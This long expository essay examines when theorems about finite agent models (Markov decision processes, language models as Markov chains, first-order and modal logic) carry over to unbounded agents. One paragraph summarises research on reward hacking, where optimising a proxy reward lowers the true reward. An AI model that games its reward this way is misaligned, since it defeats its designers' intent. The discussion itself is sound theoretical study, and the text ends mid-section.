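# When conclusions about finite agent models transfer to unbounded agents

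## What makes an agent model finite or unbounded

In decision theory and AI research, an agent is anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes. Researchers prove theorems about agents using mathematical models, which specify a set of situations, a set of available actions, and a rule for what follows each action. Most of these models are finite in some respect. They have a fixed number of situations, stop after a fixed number of steps, or contain only two agents. People then cite the theorems when discussing agents without such limits. Only some of the conclusions still hold for those agents, and it is often hard to tell which from a theorem's wording alone.

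Suppose that every action in a world is always available, and that the agent's current state and the action it just took determine its previous state. If the world has finitely many states, repeating any one action always leads the agent back to where it started.

In a model with finitely many states, repeating an action that can be uniquely undone returns the agent to its starting state after at most as many steps as there are states. The agent starts in state s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. Because there are finitely many states, one must eventually repeat. At the first repeat, step j, the agent is in a state it already occupied at step i. If i were not 0, unique undoing would force the states at steps j−1 and i−1 to be the same, which would be an earlier repeat. So i is 0, and the agent is back at its start. The running example in Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), *Algebras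 of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, is a two-by-two grid whose edges wrap around, where moving up twice from any square returns the agent to that square.

Now let the positions be the integers and let the action be "one step right". Each step can be undone in only one way, by stepping left, but an agent that keeps stepping right never returns to an earlier position. The proof used finiteness only to claim that some state must repeat, and that claim is false here.

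The number of states is only one respect in which an agent model can be finite or infinite. The horizon, which is the number of steps over which an agent's results count, may be ten or infinite. An agent may choose from a short list of policies (rules for acting) or from infinitely many. Its memory may be a fixed number of bits or unlimited. An action may have six possible outcomes, like a die roll, or a payoff with no largest value. If an agent acts on what it can prove, its designer may or may not limit the length of the proofs it searches. The number of agents also matters, since a result about two agents may not hold for two thousand. Because a model can be finite in one of these respects and infinite in another, the term "finite model" is ambiguous unless one specifies what is finite.

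### Three meanings of "unbounded"

"Unbounded" means having no fixed upper limit, and people use the word for at least three things: a single infinite model, a family of finite models of every size, and the limit that some quantity approaches as the finite models grow. These can give different answers to the same question. An agent can step right forever on a ring of n positions, as it can on an endless line. For almost half a million steps in each direction from any position, a ring of a million positions has the same layout as the line, so the line is the natural infinite version of the rings.

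| Question | Every ring, one at a time | Limit as the rings grow | The endless line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent ever return to its start? | Yes, after n steps | Yes | No |
| Does it return within 100 steps? | Only if n is at most 100 | No | No |
| Does it spend a positive share of its time at the start? | Yes, a share of 1/n | No, the share shrinks to 0 | No |

In the top row the line disagrees with the limit. In the bottom row the limit disagrees with every single ring.

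Philosophers of physics have studied this in some detail, because physicists routinely treat a gas of finitely many molecules as infinite. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, gives a geometric example. If a ball of radius 1 is stretched into an ever longer capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends), its ratio of surface area to volume approaches 2, which is also the ratio for an infinitely long cylinder. If the ball is instead stretched into an ever longer ellipsoid, the ratio approaches 3π/4, about 2.36, even though the limiting shape is the same infinite cylinder. The infinite cylinder is therefore a good stand-in for long capsules but a poor one for long ellipsoids. In other cases, there is no infinite object to use. If the ball simply grows, the ratio falls towards 0, but an infinitely large ball cannot exist, because its surface would consist of points infinitely far from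 the centre.

Many papers claim that transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, are Turing-complete, meaning that they can compute whatever any computer program can. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, point out that the proofs often let the model's context window (the stretch of text it can read at once) or its numerical precision grow with the input. Such a proof shows that each input length can be handled by some transformer, whereas Turing-completeness requires a single system that handles every length. A deployed model has a fixed window and fixed precision, so what it can compute on long inputs depends on the software that selects which text it sees next. In the versions that Cui and colleagues analyse, software that keeps replacing old text with summaries gives the system a constant amount of working memory, however long the task. Software that appends each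 new token to the end of a stored text and slides the window along it gives the system memory proportional to the length of the input.

In logic, a ring and a line are both structures, or models, meaning sets of objects with named relations and functions on them. Here the objects are positions and the only function is "right". A sentence is a statement that is true or false in a given structure. It is first-order if it uses only the named relations and functions, equality, "and", "or", "not", and "for all" and "there is" ranging over the objects. "For all x and y, if right(x) = right(y), then x = y" is a first-order sentence, true in every ring and on the line. "Some number of steps to the right leads from x back to x" is not first-order, because it ranges over numbers of steps, which are not positions. A claim transfers if its truth in every finite structure of some class guarantees its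 truth in the unbounded structures of that class. Whether a whole family of sentences transfers depends largely on compactness (if every finite part of a set of sentences can be satisfied, the whole set can be) and on the finite model property (every satisfiable formula of the logic is satisfied in some finite model).

### Chains, decision processes and policies

On a ring, each position determines the next. Most models of agents also involve chance, and the simplest of these is the Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. These probabilities depend only on the current state.

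*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that a language model is a Markov chain with a finite number of states. The state is the text in the context window. At each step the model adds a token (a word or piece of a word) and, once the window is full, drops the oldest. With a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens, the number of states is on the order of Tᴷ. A toy model with two tokens and a window of three has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. GPT-3 has about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions, while its training text had 5 × 10¹¹ tokens.

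A language model on its own is finite, so theorems about finite chains apply to it, but they may have little bearing on anything one could observe. Zekri and colleagues prove that the chain settles into a single long-run distribution over states, whatever the prompt. In their 14-state toy model, this took about 300 steps at the ordinary temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, and about 30 steps at double that temperature. At a temperature of 0.2, the chain had not settled after a million steps. If a chain with only 14 states can take that long to reach its long-run behaviour, the finiteness of GPT-3 is weak support for any claim about what it will do over a period as short as a week.

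A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds choices to a Markov chain. It has states, actions, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a starting state or a distribution over starting states. Here is one with three states, describing a robot that starts out charged. The robot has a choice only in the state Low.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
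|---|---|---|---|
| Charged | Work | 1 | Low |
| Low | Recharge | 0 | Charged |
| Low | Work | 3 | Flat |
| Flat | None | 0 | Flat |

A policy specifies either a single action in each situation, which makes it deterministic, or a probability for each action, which makes it stochastic. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a non-stationary one may also depend on the history. Fixing a stationary policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, because no choices remain.

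The return is the sum of the rewards along one run. To keep endless sums finite, theorists usually multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, counting steps from 0, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its expected return. Suppose γ = 0.9. A robot that always recharges when Low collects rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, so its return is 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. A robot that works when Low gets 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.70, then stays flat and earns nothing more. If the robot flips a fair coin each time it is Low to choose between working and recharging, its value v satisfies v = 1 + 0.9 × (½ × 3 + ½ × 0.9 × v), which gives about 3.95. The ranking depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.5, always recharging when Low returns 1.33 and working when Low returns 2.50. The two returns are equal at about γ = 0.847.

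The horizon matters in a less obvious way. Keep γ at 0.9, but stop counting after N steps. For every N of 2 or more, the best plan is to recharge until the last visit to Low and then work, because the robot will have no use for the charge afterwards. That plan is non-stationary, since the robot has to know how much time is left. Its value is 3.70 for two steps, 4.00 for four and 5.03 for twenty, and it approaches 5.26, the value of the best policy over an endless horizon. But that policy is to recharge always. "An optimal robot ends up flat" is true at every finite horizon from two steps up, and false at the infinite one, even though the values converge exactly as one would hope. A theorem that the best achievable values converge therefore doesn't settle how the optimal agent behaves in the limit. (Infinite MDPs bring further trouble, including cases with no best policy at all.)

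This robot also shows that a model can be finite in one respect and infinite in another. It has three states and only two deterministic stationary policies that differ in a way that matters, but it has infinitely many stochastic ones, one for each probability of working when Low. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study this setting, with finitely many states and actions, and ask when a stand-in for the true reward is safe to optimise. Their answer depends on which policies the agent may use. If it may use any stochastic policy, then outside trivial cases some change of policy raises the return on the stand-in and lowers it on the true reward. For any finite set of policies, there are non-trivial pairs of reward functions with no such conflict. The number of states is finite in both cases, so checking it alone would not show which result applies.

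### Two directions of inference

People use conclusions about finite cases to make claims about unbounded AI systems, and vice versa. In the first case, someone proves or observes something for bounded cases and concludes that it holds without the bound. This matters because developers study agents in small environments and short episodes, then release systems that read files, call tools and run for as long as the user likes.

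Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that no single transformer with fixed finite precision can do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even if it writes out its intermediate steps. Earlier constructions, which gave a transformer for each maximum input length n, therefore don't extend to a single transformer for all lengths. A sum such as 1 + 1 + … + 1 has a different answer for each number of terms, and past some length the model can't distinguish the cases because its encoding of positions starts to repeat and small attention weights round to zero. But for any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer program), there is an agent that combines the same kind of transformer with a separate memory and simple tools, and reproduces the machine's output on inputs of any length. So the model's finiteness may not limit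 the agent if the agent's memory can grow.

Conclusions can also transfer in the other direction, from an idealised agent with unlimited resources to a real one. *Unbounded analysis*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, illustrates this with chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how to play perfectly by searching every legal continuation. The search tree is finite, because a game ends after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, but no physical computer could search it. "Unbounded" here means only "needing more computing power than anyone could have", which is looser than any of the three meanings above. Deep Blue needed several new ideas to beat the world champion in 1997. Shannon's solution had shown what the problem was, which is the main case for this kind of work, but it didn't show how a machine with limited time would play.

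Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the best-known ideal agent in AI theory. It considers every computable environment, gives each one a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the environment's program in bits, and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. Its definition leaves out the agent's own computation. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) contrasts this with agents that have a fixed budget of work.

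In *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, johnswentworth (2020) gives a partly logical reason to study unbounded agents. Removing the limits on data and computing power only relaxes a problem, because any solution that works within the limits also works without them. So if a safety problem has no solution even with unlimited computing power, it has none with less. But a solution that needs unlimited computing power may not work with less. John_Maxwell commented on the post that some failures appear only in the limit and may be quirks of one particular infinite algorithm. johnswentworth agreed that a failure of one such algorithm doesn't show that the safety problem is hard, since a designer can use another.

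The argument also requires that removing the limit on computing power change nothing else, but with AIXI it does. Demski and Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that AIXI has to be much bigger than its environment. A real agent is part of its world, so it has to reason about a place that contains itself and perhaps other agents as complex as it is. AIXI's size removes that difficulty, so its success is weak evidence about agents that still face it.

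None of this rules out treating a large finite system as infinite. Jeremy Butterfield's *Less is Different* (2011) defends the practice in physics on the grounds that the infinite description is convenient and as accurate as one needs. The accuracy has to be checked separately for each quantity, as the capsule and the ellipsoid show, and for an AI system nobody may have checked it. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start instead from the agent's limits. They call an agent bounded-optimal if its program is the best that its machine could run in its environment. They also define a weaker, asymptotic version, modelled on how complexity theory judges algorithms. This version reintroduces one of the three kinds of unboundedness, a guarantee about a whole family of ever harder cases.

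## First-order claims: what finite structures keep and lose

A first-order sentence that is true in every structure is true in every finite one, but a sentence that is true in every finite structure may be false in some infinite ones. The claims that fail to transfer in this way are exactly those whose negations have infinite models but no finite ones.

Take a set of states with one relation, "better than". The relation is a strict order if no state is better than itself and if, whenever x is better than y and y is better than z, x is better than z. Now consider the claim "if 'better than' is a strict order, some state has nothing better". Writing B(x, y) for "x is better than y", its negation is the conjunction of three sentences:

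- ∀x ¬B(x, x)
- ∀x ∀y ∀z (if B(x, y) and B(y, z), then B(x, z))
- ∀x ∃y B(y, x)

No finite structure satisfies all three sentences. A sequence of moves, each to a better state, can never return to an earlier state, because that state would then be better than itself. With n states, the sequence must therefore end within n − 1 moves, at a state with nothing better. Kirst and Larchey-Wendling (2021), in *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq*, give a computer-checked proof of the general fact that no chain in a finite strict order is longer than the order's list of elements. The natural numbers do satisfy all three sentences if larger numbers count as better. An agent instructed to "choose an option that no other option beats" can always obey if it has finitely many options, but may be unable to if it has infinitely many.

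### Endless lists of requirements

The compactness theorem says that a set of first-order sentences has a model if every finite subset of it does, but this is false if the models have to be finite. *An Improved Homomorphism Preservation Theorem From Lower Bounds in Circuit Complexity* (Rossman, 2016) gives the standard counterexample, the set of sentences "there are at least n distinct states" for n = 1, 2, 3, …. Any finite subset is satisfied by a structure with as many states as the largest n in it, but no finite structure satisfies the whole set.

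No first-order sentence is true in exactly the finite structures. Suppose F were such a sentence, and add it to the list of sentences "there are at least n elements", one for each n. Every finite part of the longer list is true in some large enough finite structure. By compactness, the whole list is then true in some structure, which would have to be both finite and infinite. So a researcher can write "the agent has at most a million states" as a first-order assumption, but not "the agent has finitely many states".

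Suppose a designer requires, for each n, that an agent's position after n steps differ from all its earlier positions. A large enough ring of positions meets any finite number of these requirements, but only an infinite structure, such as an endless line, meets them all. Showing that some finite agent can meet each finite batch of requirements therefore doesn't show that one finite agent can meet the whole list. Conflicts are also harder to find when only finite agents are allowed. If infinite structures are allowed too, every contradictory list of first-order requirements has a finite part that is already contradictory, so a finite proof can demonstrate the conflict. But checking finite parts of the designer's list would never reveal that no finite agent can meet all of it.

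Compactness can supply infinite models that nobody who wrote the requirements would have had in mind. Suppose the requirements are "the agent shuts down at some step", "it does not shut down at step 0", "it does not shut down at step 1", and so on forever. Every finite part of this list has a model, so by compactness the whole list has one. In that model, the agent shuts down at an extra step that comes after all the numbered ones.

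### Which valid claims an algorithm can list

By Gödel's completeness theorem, every first-order sentence true in all structures has a proof. Proofs are finite strings, so an algorithm can list every such sentence by generating all the proofs. But in 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide whether a first-order sentence has a finite model. Gurevich (2023) explains in *The umbilical cord of finite model theory* that, as a result, no algorithm can list the sentences true in all finite structures, so no proof system can be complete for them.

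The usual proof turns the run of a Turing machine into a structure. The objects serve both as moments in time and as positions on the machine's tape, and they have a linear order with a first element. Some relations record which symbol is at position p at time t. Others record the machine's internal state at time t and the position of its head. For any machine, one can write a long sentence that is true exactly when all of this holds:

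- at the first moment the tape is blank and the head is at the first position
- at every moment each position has one symbol, and the machine is in one state with its head in one place
- each moment follows from the one before by the machine's instructions
- at some moment the machine halts

If the machine halts after t steps, the record of its run is a finite model of the sentence, since the head can't have moved more than t positions. If the machine never halts, the sentence has no finite model, though it may have an infinite one in which the halt comes at a moment later than all the numbered ones. An algorithm that could decide which sentences have finite models could also decide which machines halt, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

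| Task for an algorithm | All structures | Finite structures only |
|---|---|---|
| List the valid sentences | Possible, by listing proofs | Impossible |
| List the sentences that have a model | Impossible | Possible, by going through the finite structures in turn |

No algorithm can list all the first-order sentences that are valid in finite structures. A sentence is valid in finite structures if and only if its negation has no finite model, and an algorithm can list the sentences that do have finite models. If another algorithm could list the finitely valid sentences, we could run the two side by side. For any given sentence, either the sentence would appear on the list of valid sentences or its negation would appear on the list of sentences with finite models. We could then decide whether any sentence is valid in finite structures, which Trakhtenbrot proved undecidable.

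Kirst and Larchey-Wendling's checked proof shows that the problem is undecidable even when the vocabulary has only one relation between two objects, such as "better than" or "leads to". An algorithm can decide it when the vocabulary has only properties of single objects, such as "is harmful" or "is reversible".

There is also no computable limit on how far to search. If one could calculate, from a sentence, a size that its smallest finite model never exceeds, one could check every structure up to that size and have the answer. So when a search through all agents with up to twenty states finds no counterexample to a claim, no general formula tells the searcher whether twenty was enough. (Some writers also use Trakhtenbrot's theorem to argue that nobody can verify the safety of AI systems, which takes further assumptions.)

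### Claims that survive changes to the model

Researchers often know how a claim responds to changes in the model before they know how to prove it. For example, a safety claim may stay true when we remove states, and a claim about what an agent can do may stay true when we grant it more permissions. Preservation theorems connect this behaviour to the form of the logical sentence that expresses the claim.

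| Changes that never make the claim false | Example | Form the claim can take, over all structures | Does the theorem hold over finite structures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing states (Łoś–Tarski theorem) | "No single step leads from a safe state to a harmful one" | "For all" quantifiers only | No |
| Adding pairs to a relation, such as new permissions (Lyndon's theorem) | "Every user has permission to contact some administrator" | No "not" in front of that relation | No |
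| Merging states, adding states and adding pairs to relations (homomorphism preservation) | "Some two-step route leads from a public state to a secret one" | Only "there is", "and" and "or" | Yes |

Preservation theorems can fail on finite structures, even though any first-order sentence valid on all structures is valid on finite ones. This is possible because the theorems are not first-order sentences but claims about all first-order sentences, of the form "if a sentence stays true under a certain change to a structure, it is equivalent to a sentence of a certain form". Sankaran (2018) points out in *A Generalization of the Łoś-Tarski Preservation Theorem* that moving to a smaller class of structures weakens both the hypothesis and the conclusion, since the sentence must stay true under fewer changes and the two sentences must agree on fewer structures.

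Beth's definability theorem, another classical result, is false when only finite structures count. Gurevich recalls that he found this out after hearing Moshe Vardi apply the theorem to databases in 1982. He had asked whether the databases might be infinite, and Vardi had said yes.

*Forbidden Induced Subgraphs and the Łoś-Tarski Theorem* (Chen and Flum, 2020) shows why the Łoś–Tarski theorem would be useful to a safety inspector. A claim with k "for all" quantifiers and no others is false of a structure only if it is already false of some k or fewer of its objects, so checking every group of k states is enough. Such a claim also transfers from finite models to unbounded ones, since any counterexample contains a finite one.

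William Tait found in 1959 that on finite structures a claim can stay true after any removal and still have no such form. Chen and Flum give the details, which can be retold as a story about a dangerous plan. A plan is an ordered row of steps. Only the first step may carry a "start" mark, only the last may carry a "goal" mark, and a link may join a step only to the next. A plan may lack some of these marks and links, and it is complete if it has them all. The safety claim is "this plan is incomplete".

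For finite plans, the claim survives the removal of any steps. Suppose the steps left after a removal formed a complete plan. Its marks would show that nothing came before or after it in the original, and its links would show that nothing came in between, so no steps could have been removed. However, the claim is not equivalent to any claim that uses only "for all" quantifiers. Suppose it were equivalent to one with k of them, and take a complete plan with k + 1 steps. Any k or fewer of its steps form an incomplete plan, so the "for all" claim is true of every such group and therefore of the whole plan. But the original claim is false of the whole plan, because the plan is complete.

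The original theorem still holds because infinite plans behave differently. For example, a plan can have a first step, a second, a third and so on forever, then a single step c, then an endless run of steps that ends with a third-last, a second-last and a last. Every possible link is present, but c has none because no step comes directly before or after it. The plan is therefore incomplete, and removing c makes it complete.

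Chen and Flum prove that the same failure occurs for ordinary graphs. They also prove that even when a "for all" version exists on finite structures, no algorithm can always find it, and its length can exceed any computable function of the length of the original. Over all structures, a search through proofs will eventually find an equivalent version if one exists. The theorem does hold in some restricted classes of finite structures, given mild conditions on the class. Sankaran's survey of these includes graphs without cycles and graphs in which each point has at most a fixed number of neighbours. The theorem may therefore hold for environments in which every state has only a few neighbouring states, even though it fails for finite environments in general.

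Lyndon's theorem remained open for finite structures for 28 years, until Miklós Ajtai and Gurevich refuted it in 1987 with a very hard proof. Kuperberg (2022) gives a much simpler counterexample in *Positive First-order Logic on Words and Graphs*. It can be described as a schedule that sets which of three monitors, A, B and C, are on in each time slot. The schedule passes if all three monitors are on in some slot, or if A is on in the first slot, B in the second, C in the third, and so on in complete rounds. Switching on more monitors never makes a passing schedule fail. A first-order sentence can express this rule, but Kuperberg proves that any such sentence must refer somewhere to a monitor being off.

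Two long schedules show why. The first repeats A, B, C, with one monitor on per slot, and it passes. The second is one slot shorter and has two monitors on in every slot: AB, BC, CA, and so on, ending with AB, BC. It fails because its last round is unfinished. Yet whether we count from the start or from the end, every slot in the second schedule has the monitor on that the matching slot in the first has, plus another. A sentence that never mentions a monitor being off can therefore distinguish the schedules only by their exact length, and a sentence of fixed size can't do that once they are long enough.

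Despite these failures, Rossman proved that the homomorphism preservation theorem holds for finite structures. A homomorphism is a map from one structure to another that keeps every relation in place, though it may merge objects, and the target may have extra objects and relations. If a first-order claim stays true under every homomorphism between finite structures, then on finite structures it is equivalent to saying that at least one pattern from some finite list of finite patterns occurs. A security team trying to establish that an attack is possible would then have a finite list of patterns to look for. If the original sentence nests its quantifiers k deep, Rossman's later proof shows that the new one needs a depth at most polynomial in k, where the earlier bound grew faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Over all structures, finite and infinite, depth k is enough.

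Rossman's theorem covers structures with relations but no functions. Ham (2015), in *Relativised Homomorphism Preservation at the Finite Level*, shows that the corresponding statement fails for finite bounded lattices, which are ordered structures with two operations. So a modeller who describes transitions with a next-state function can't simply cite Rossman. Eric Rosen's theorem about modal logic is another of the few classical results that still hold for finite structures.

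### A test for transfer

The trouble comes from negations that have only infinite models, so it helps to know which kinds of sentence never have this problem. *An Extension of Trakhtenbrot's Theorem* (Jaakkola, 2021) shows that rewriting sentences in a restricted syntax isn't enough to avoid undecidability. If a fragment of first-order logic can express everything the full logic can on finite structures, has a syntax that an algorithm can recognise, and lets an algorithm join two sentences with "and", then it has the same undecidability that Trakhtenbrot proved for the full logic. A decidable fragment must therefore lack at least one of these properties. The three fragments below exclude function symbols, and every satisfiable sentence in them has a finite model.

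| Fragment | Restriction | Size of a smallest model |
|---|---|---|
| "There are, for all" | Every "there is" comes before every "for all" | At most the number of "there is" quantifiers plus named objects, or 1 if there are none |
| Two-variable logic | Only two variable names, though a sentence may reuse them | At most exponential in the length of the sentence |
| Guarded fragment | Each quantifier ranges only over objects that some relation ties to those already under discussion | At most doubly exponential in the length of the sentence |

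The bound for the "there are, for all" class has a short proof. Given any model where such a sentence is true, we can keep one witness for each "there is", along with any named objects, and remove the rest. The "for all" part stays true because it already held for every object, including the ones we kept.

A claim transfers if its assumptions and the negation of its conclusion together belong to one of these fragments, because any counterexample then guarantees a finite one. The size bound gives the number of states to check.

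Decision theorists use money pumps to argue that preferences should be consistent. An agent that will pay a little to swap what it has for something it prefers may end up where it began, but poorer, after a series of swaps. The claim is that no agent whose preferences form a strict order can fall for a pump with three swaps. Its negation has the form "there are x, y and z such that y is better than x, z is better than y and x is better than z", followed by the two "for all" conditions for a strict order. This is in the "there are, for all" class with three "there is" quantifiers, so if the claim had a counterexample, it would have one with at most three options. There are 2 + 16 + 512 = 530 ways to define a relation on one, two or three labelled options. None is a counterexample, so the claim holds for any number of options, finite or infinite. By the same argument, a pump with n swaps needs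 at most n options.

The other claim is that if every agent has an overseer, then some agent oversees itself or some two agents oversee each other. An endless chain of command, in which agent 1 oversees agent 0, agent 2 oversees agent 1 and so on, is a counterexample. The claim also fails for finite groups. Its negation needs only two variables, so the infinite counterexample guarantees a finite one. One example is three agents in a ring, each overseeing the next.

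Suppose we also assume that anyone who oversees an overseer also oversees that overseer's agents. This assumption has three variables and no single relation that contains them all, and the assumption that everyone has an overseer puts a "there is" after a "for all". The claim's negation therefore no longer fits any of the fragments, so the test can't settle whether the claim transfers. Here it doesn't, because it is the "better than" claim in different words. Other claims outside the fragments do transfer, but showing that takes a separate argument.

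Software verification uses the same idea. Elad and Shoham (2026), in *Decidability Results for Fragments of First-Order Logic via a Symbolic Model Property*, explain that a verification tool may run forever on a false claim if it can't find a counterexample, leaving its user with nothing to act on. In a fragment with the finite model property, the tool can always find one eventually. Elad and Shoham also prove that some fragments are decidable even though certain sentences in them have only infinite models. Their method uses finite descriptions of infinite structures, in which sets of integers or strings supply the objects and formulas define the relations. The counterexample to the "better than" claim can be described this way, with the integers from 0 up as the objects and "y is better than x" defined as y > x.

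### Why "a bad state can be reached" is not first-order

Many safety claims are about what an agent can eventually reach. First-order logic can easily express reachability within any fixed number of steps. For example, "the bad state is within two steps of the start" is a first-order sentence. But if the only vocabulary is "start", "bad" and "there is a step from x to y", no first-order sentence expresses that the bad state can be reached in some finite number of steps.

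Compactness shows that no first-order sentence expresses reachability over all structures. Suppose a sentence R meant "the bad state can be reached". For every n, add the sentence "the bad state is not within n steps of the start". Every finite subset of these sentences has a model, so the whole set has one. In that model the bad state can be reached, but not in any finite number of steps, which is a contradiction, so R doesn't exist. But this proof uses an infinite model, so it leaves open whether some sentence expresses reachability correctly on finite structures alone.

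*Finite Model Theory and Game Comonads* (Dimitriadis, Yeung and colleagues, 2023) describes the Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé game, which compares two structures. Two players, the spoiler and the duplicator, play k rounds. In each round the spoiler picks an object from either structure, and the duplicator answers with an object from the other. The duplicator wins if the objects picked from one structure stand in the same relations as their counterparts in the other. If the duplicator can always win, the two structures agree on every first-order sentence whose quantifiers nest at most k deep.

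For reachability, take two buildings, each with two one-way corridors of equal length. In the first building, one corridor runs from the start to the bad state, and the other runs from an ordinary room to a dead end. The second building swaps where the corridors end, so the start leads to the dead end and the ordinary room leads to the bad state. The agent can reach the bad state only in the first building.

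Corridors of 2^(k+1) steps (16 steps for three rounds) are long enough for the duplicator to survive k rounds. If the spoiler picks a room close to an end of a corridor or to an earlier pick, the duplicator copies the exact distance. Otherwise, the duplicator also picks a room far from all ends and earlier picks. To expose the difference, the spoiler must link the start of its corridor to the far end through short gaps, and each round can at best halve the longest gap. Since a suitable pair of finite buildings exists for every k, no first-order sentence expresses reachability, even on finite structures.

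The buildings illustrate a general property of first-order logic called locality. Whether a first-order sentence is true depends only on which kinds of neighbourhood, up to some fixed radius, occur in the structure, and on how many times each occurs, up to some fixed count. Both buildings have one start, one bad state, one ordinary entrance, one dead end and the same number of middle rooms. They differ only in which end goes with which beginning, and no small neighbourhood contains both ends of a long corridor. (Comparison games also help to prove the zero–one laws, which are about what is true in almost all large finite structures.)

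Engineers often work around this by treating "comes somewhere after" as a basic relation and writing axioms for it. The axioms are true of real reachability, but they also have unintended models. *Proving Cutoff Bounds for Safety Properties in First-Order Logic* (Lotan, Frenkel and Shoham, 2024) gives an example with a network of computers arranged in a tree. Each computer stops once all its children have reported that they have stopped. The safety claim is that when the root has stopped, every computer has. This is true in a finite tree, by induction along the path from the root to any computer.

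Lotan and colleagues' first-order description takes "is a descendant of" as basic and defines a child as a descendant with nobody in between. All the tree axioms hold if the root is at 0, the other computers are at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each computer is a descendant of every computer nearer to 0. But there is always another computer between the root and any of its descendants, so the root has infinitely many descendants and no children. The condition "all my children have reported" is then trivially true of the root, which stops at once while every other computer is still running. Lotan and colleagues regard this counterexample as spurious because real networks are finite, but it means the claim can't be proved from the axioms by ordinary first-order reasoning.

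A single finite structure is sometimes enough to prove that an agent with infinitely many possible states never reaches a bad one. In *Finite Model Finding for Parameterized Verification*, Lisitsa (2010) encodes a system's behavior as axioms, so that if a state can be reached, a sentence saying so follows from them. Suppose an agent starts at position 0 and moves forward two places at each step. The axioms are "0 is reached" and "if x is reached, so is x + 2". If the agent could get to position 7, "7 is reached" would follow, so a structure in which the axioms are true and "7 is reached" is false proves that the agent never gets there. This structure needs only two objects, "even" and "odd". Adding 1 swaps them, so adding 2 leaves each unchanged, and only "even" is reached. Lisitsa uses automatic finite model finders to search for such structures, and proves that this method can solve every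 safety problem that regular model checking, an established method for infinite systems, can solve.

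## Claims about knowledge and time

A claim about what an agent knows, or about what can happen next, usually transfers from finite models to infinite ones. Logicians write such claims in modal logic, where a formula is true or false at a particular state and refers to other states only through the links leading out of it. Basic modal logic translates into two-variable logic, so it meets the condition for transfer given above. This argument doesn't cover "later than" or the relations in standard models of knowledge, because they are transitive and transitivity takes three variables to state. A method called filtration covers these cases.

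### Possible worlds

A Kripke model consists of a set of states (or "possible worlds"), a relation for each agent that links each state to the states the agent considers possible there, and a list of the basic facts true at each state. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which Alice and Bob plan to meet at noon. By 11:50 each knows whether they themselves will be on time, but not whether the other will. The model has four states, and Alice can't tell apart two states that differ only in whether Bob is late.

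An agent knows something at a world if it is true at every world the agent considers possible there. So if Alice and Bob will both be on time, Alice knows that she will be, but doesn't know that Bob will be. She does know that Bob knows whether he will be on time, because that is true at both worlds she considers possible.

For claims about time, the links lead from each state either to the states that can come next or to all later states. The formula ◇p means p is true at some linked state, and □p means p is true at every linked state.

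### Shrinking a model by merging states

Take an infinite chain of times 0, 1, 2, …, each with a link to every later time. An agent files a report at times 0, 1, 4, 9 and so on. Write r for "the agent files a report now". The claim □◇r, "at every later time, another report is still to come", is true throughout the chain. Filtration turns the chain into a finite model of the same claim:

1. List the claim and all its subformulas. Here these are r, ◇r and □◇r.
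2. Merge all states that agree on every formula in the list. With n formulas there are at most 2ⁿ patterns of true and false, and so at most 2ⁿ merged states. Here the limit is eight, but ◇r and □◇r are true at all times, so only two remain, "report" and "no report".
3. Link one merged state to another if some state in the first had a link to some state in the second. Here each merged state has links to both, including itself.
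4. Give each merged state the basic facts that its members share.

The claim □◇r is true in the two-state model. More generally, every formula on the list keeps its truth value after merging, which one can check by working up from the shortest formulas. Basic facts keep their truth values by step 4, and formulas built with "and", "or" and "not" keep theirs because their parts do. If ◇p is true at a state s, then s has a link to some state t where p is true, so merged s has a link to merged t, where p is also true.

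In the other direction, suppose ◇p is true at merged s. Then merged s links to a merged state where p is true, and that link comes from an original link from some s′ in merged s to some t′ in the other merged state. Since p is true at t′, ◇p is true at s′. Because ◇p is on the list, it has the same truth value at s and s′, so it is also true at s. The argument for □p is similar.

This proof needs every subformula to be on the list. In *Some Common Mistakes in the Teaching and Textbooks of Modal Logic*, Wen (2020) found two textbooks that leave some out when proving the finite model property for the modal logic K5. The result is true, and Wen gives a correct proof.

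If a modal claim is false somewhere in an infinite model, filtration produces a finite model where it is also false. A single modal claim that is valid in all finite models is therefore valid in all models. To decide whether the claim is valid, it is enough to check models with up to 2ⁿ states, where n is the number of its subformulas.

If a claim is only about some class of models, the merged model has to belong to that class. Merging can break transitivity, but *Two types of filtrations for wK4 and its relatives* (2024) notes that adding the missing shortcut links repairs it without changing the truth of any formula on the list. According to *On decidable extensions of Propositional Dynamic Logic with Converse* (2023), filtration works for several standard logics, including S5, the usual logic of knowledge. (Provability logic also has the finite model property.)

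But merging can't preserve the rule that no time is later than itself. In the two-state model, "no report" is later than "no report". No modal formula can rule out such loops, so a finite model with a loop can stand in for an endless chain. This is how modal logic avoids the problem with "better than", where the three first-order sentences had an infinite model but no finite one. If a researcher requires that time never end and never loop, no finite model qualifies, so every claim is trivially true in all qualifying finite models.

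### Claims with no fixed horizon

A basic modal formula can describe only what lies within a fixed number of links from a state. The modal mu-calculus removes this limit by letting formulas define sets of states recursively. For example, the states from which an agent can reach a bad state form the smallest set that contains every bad state and every state with a link into the set.

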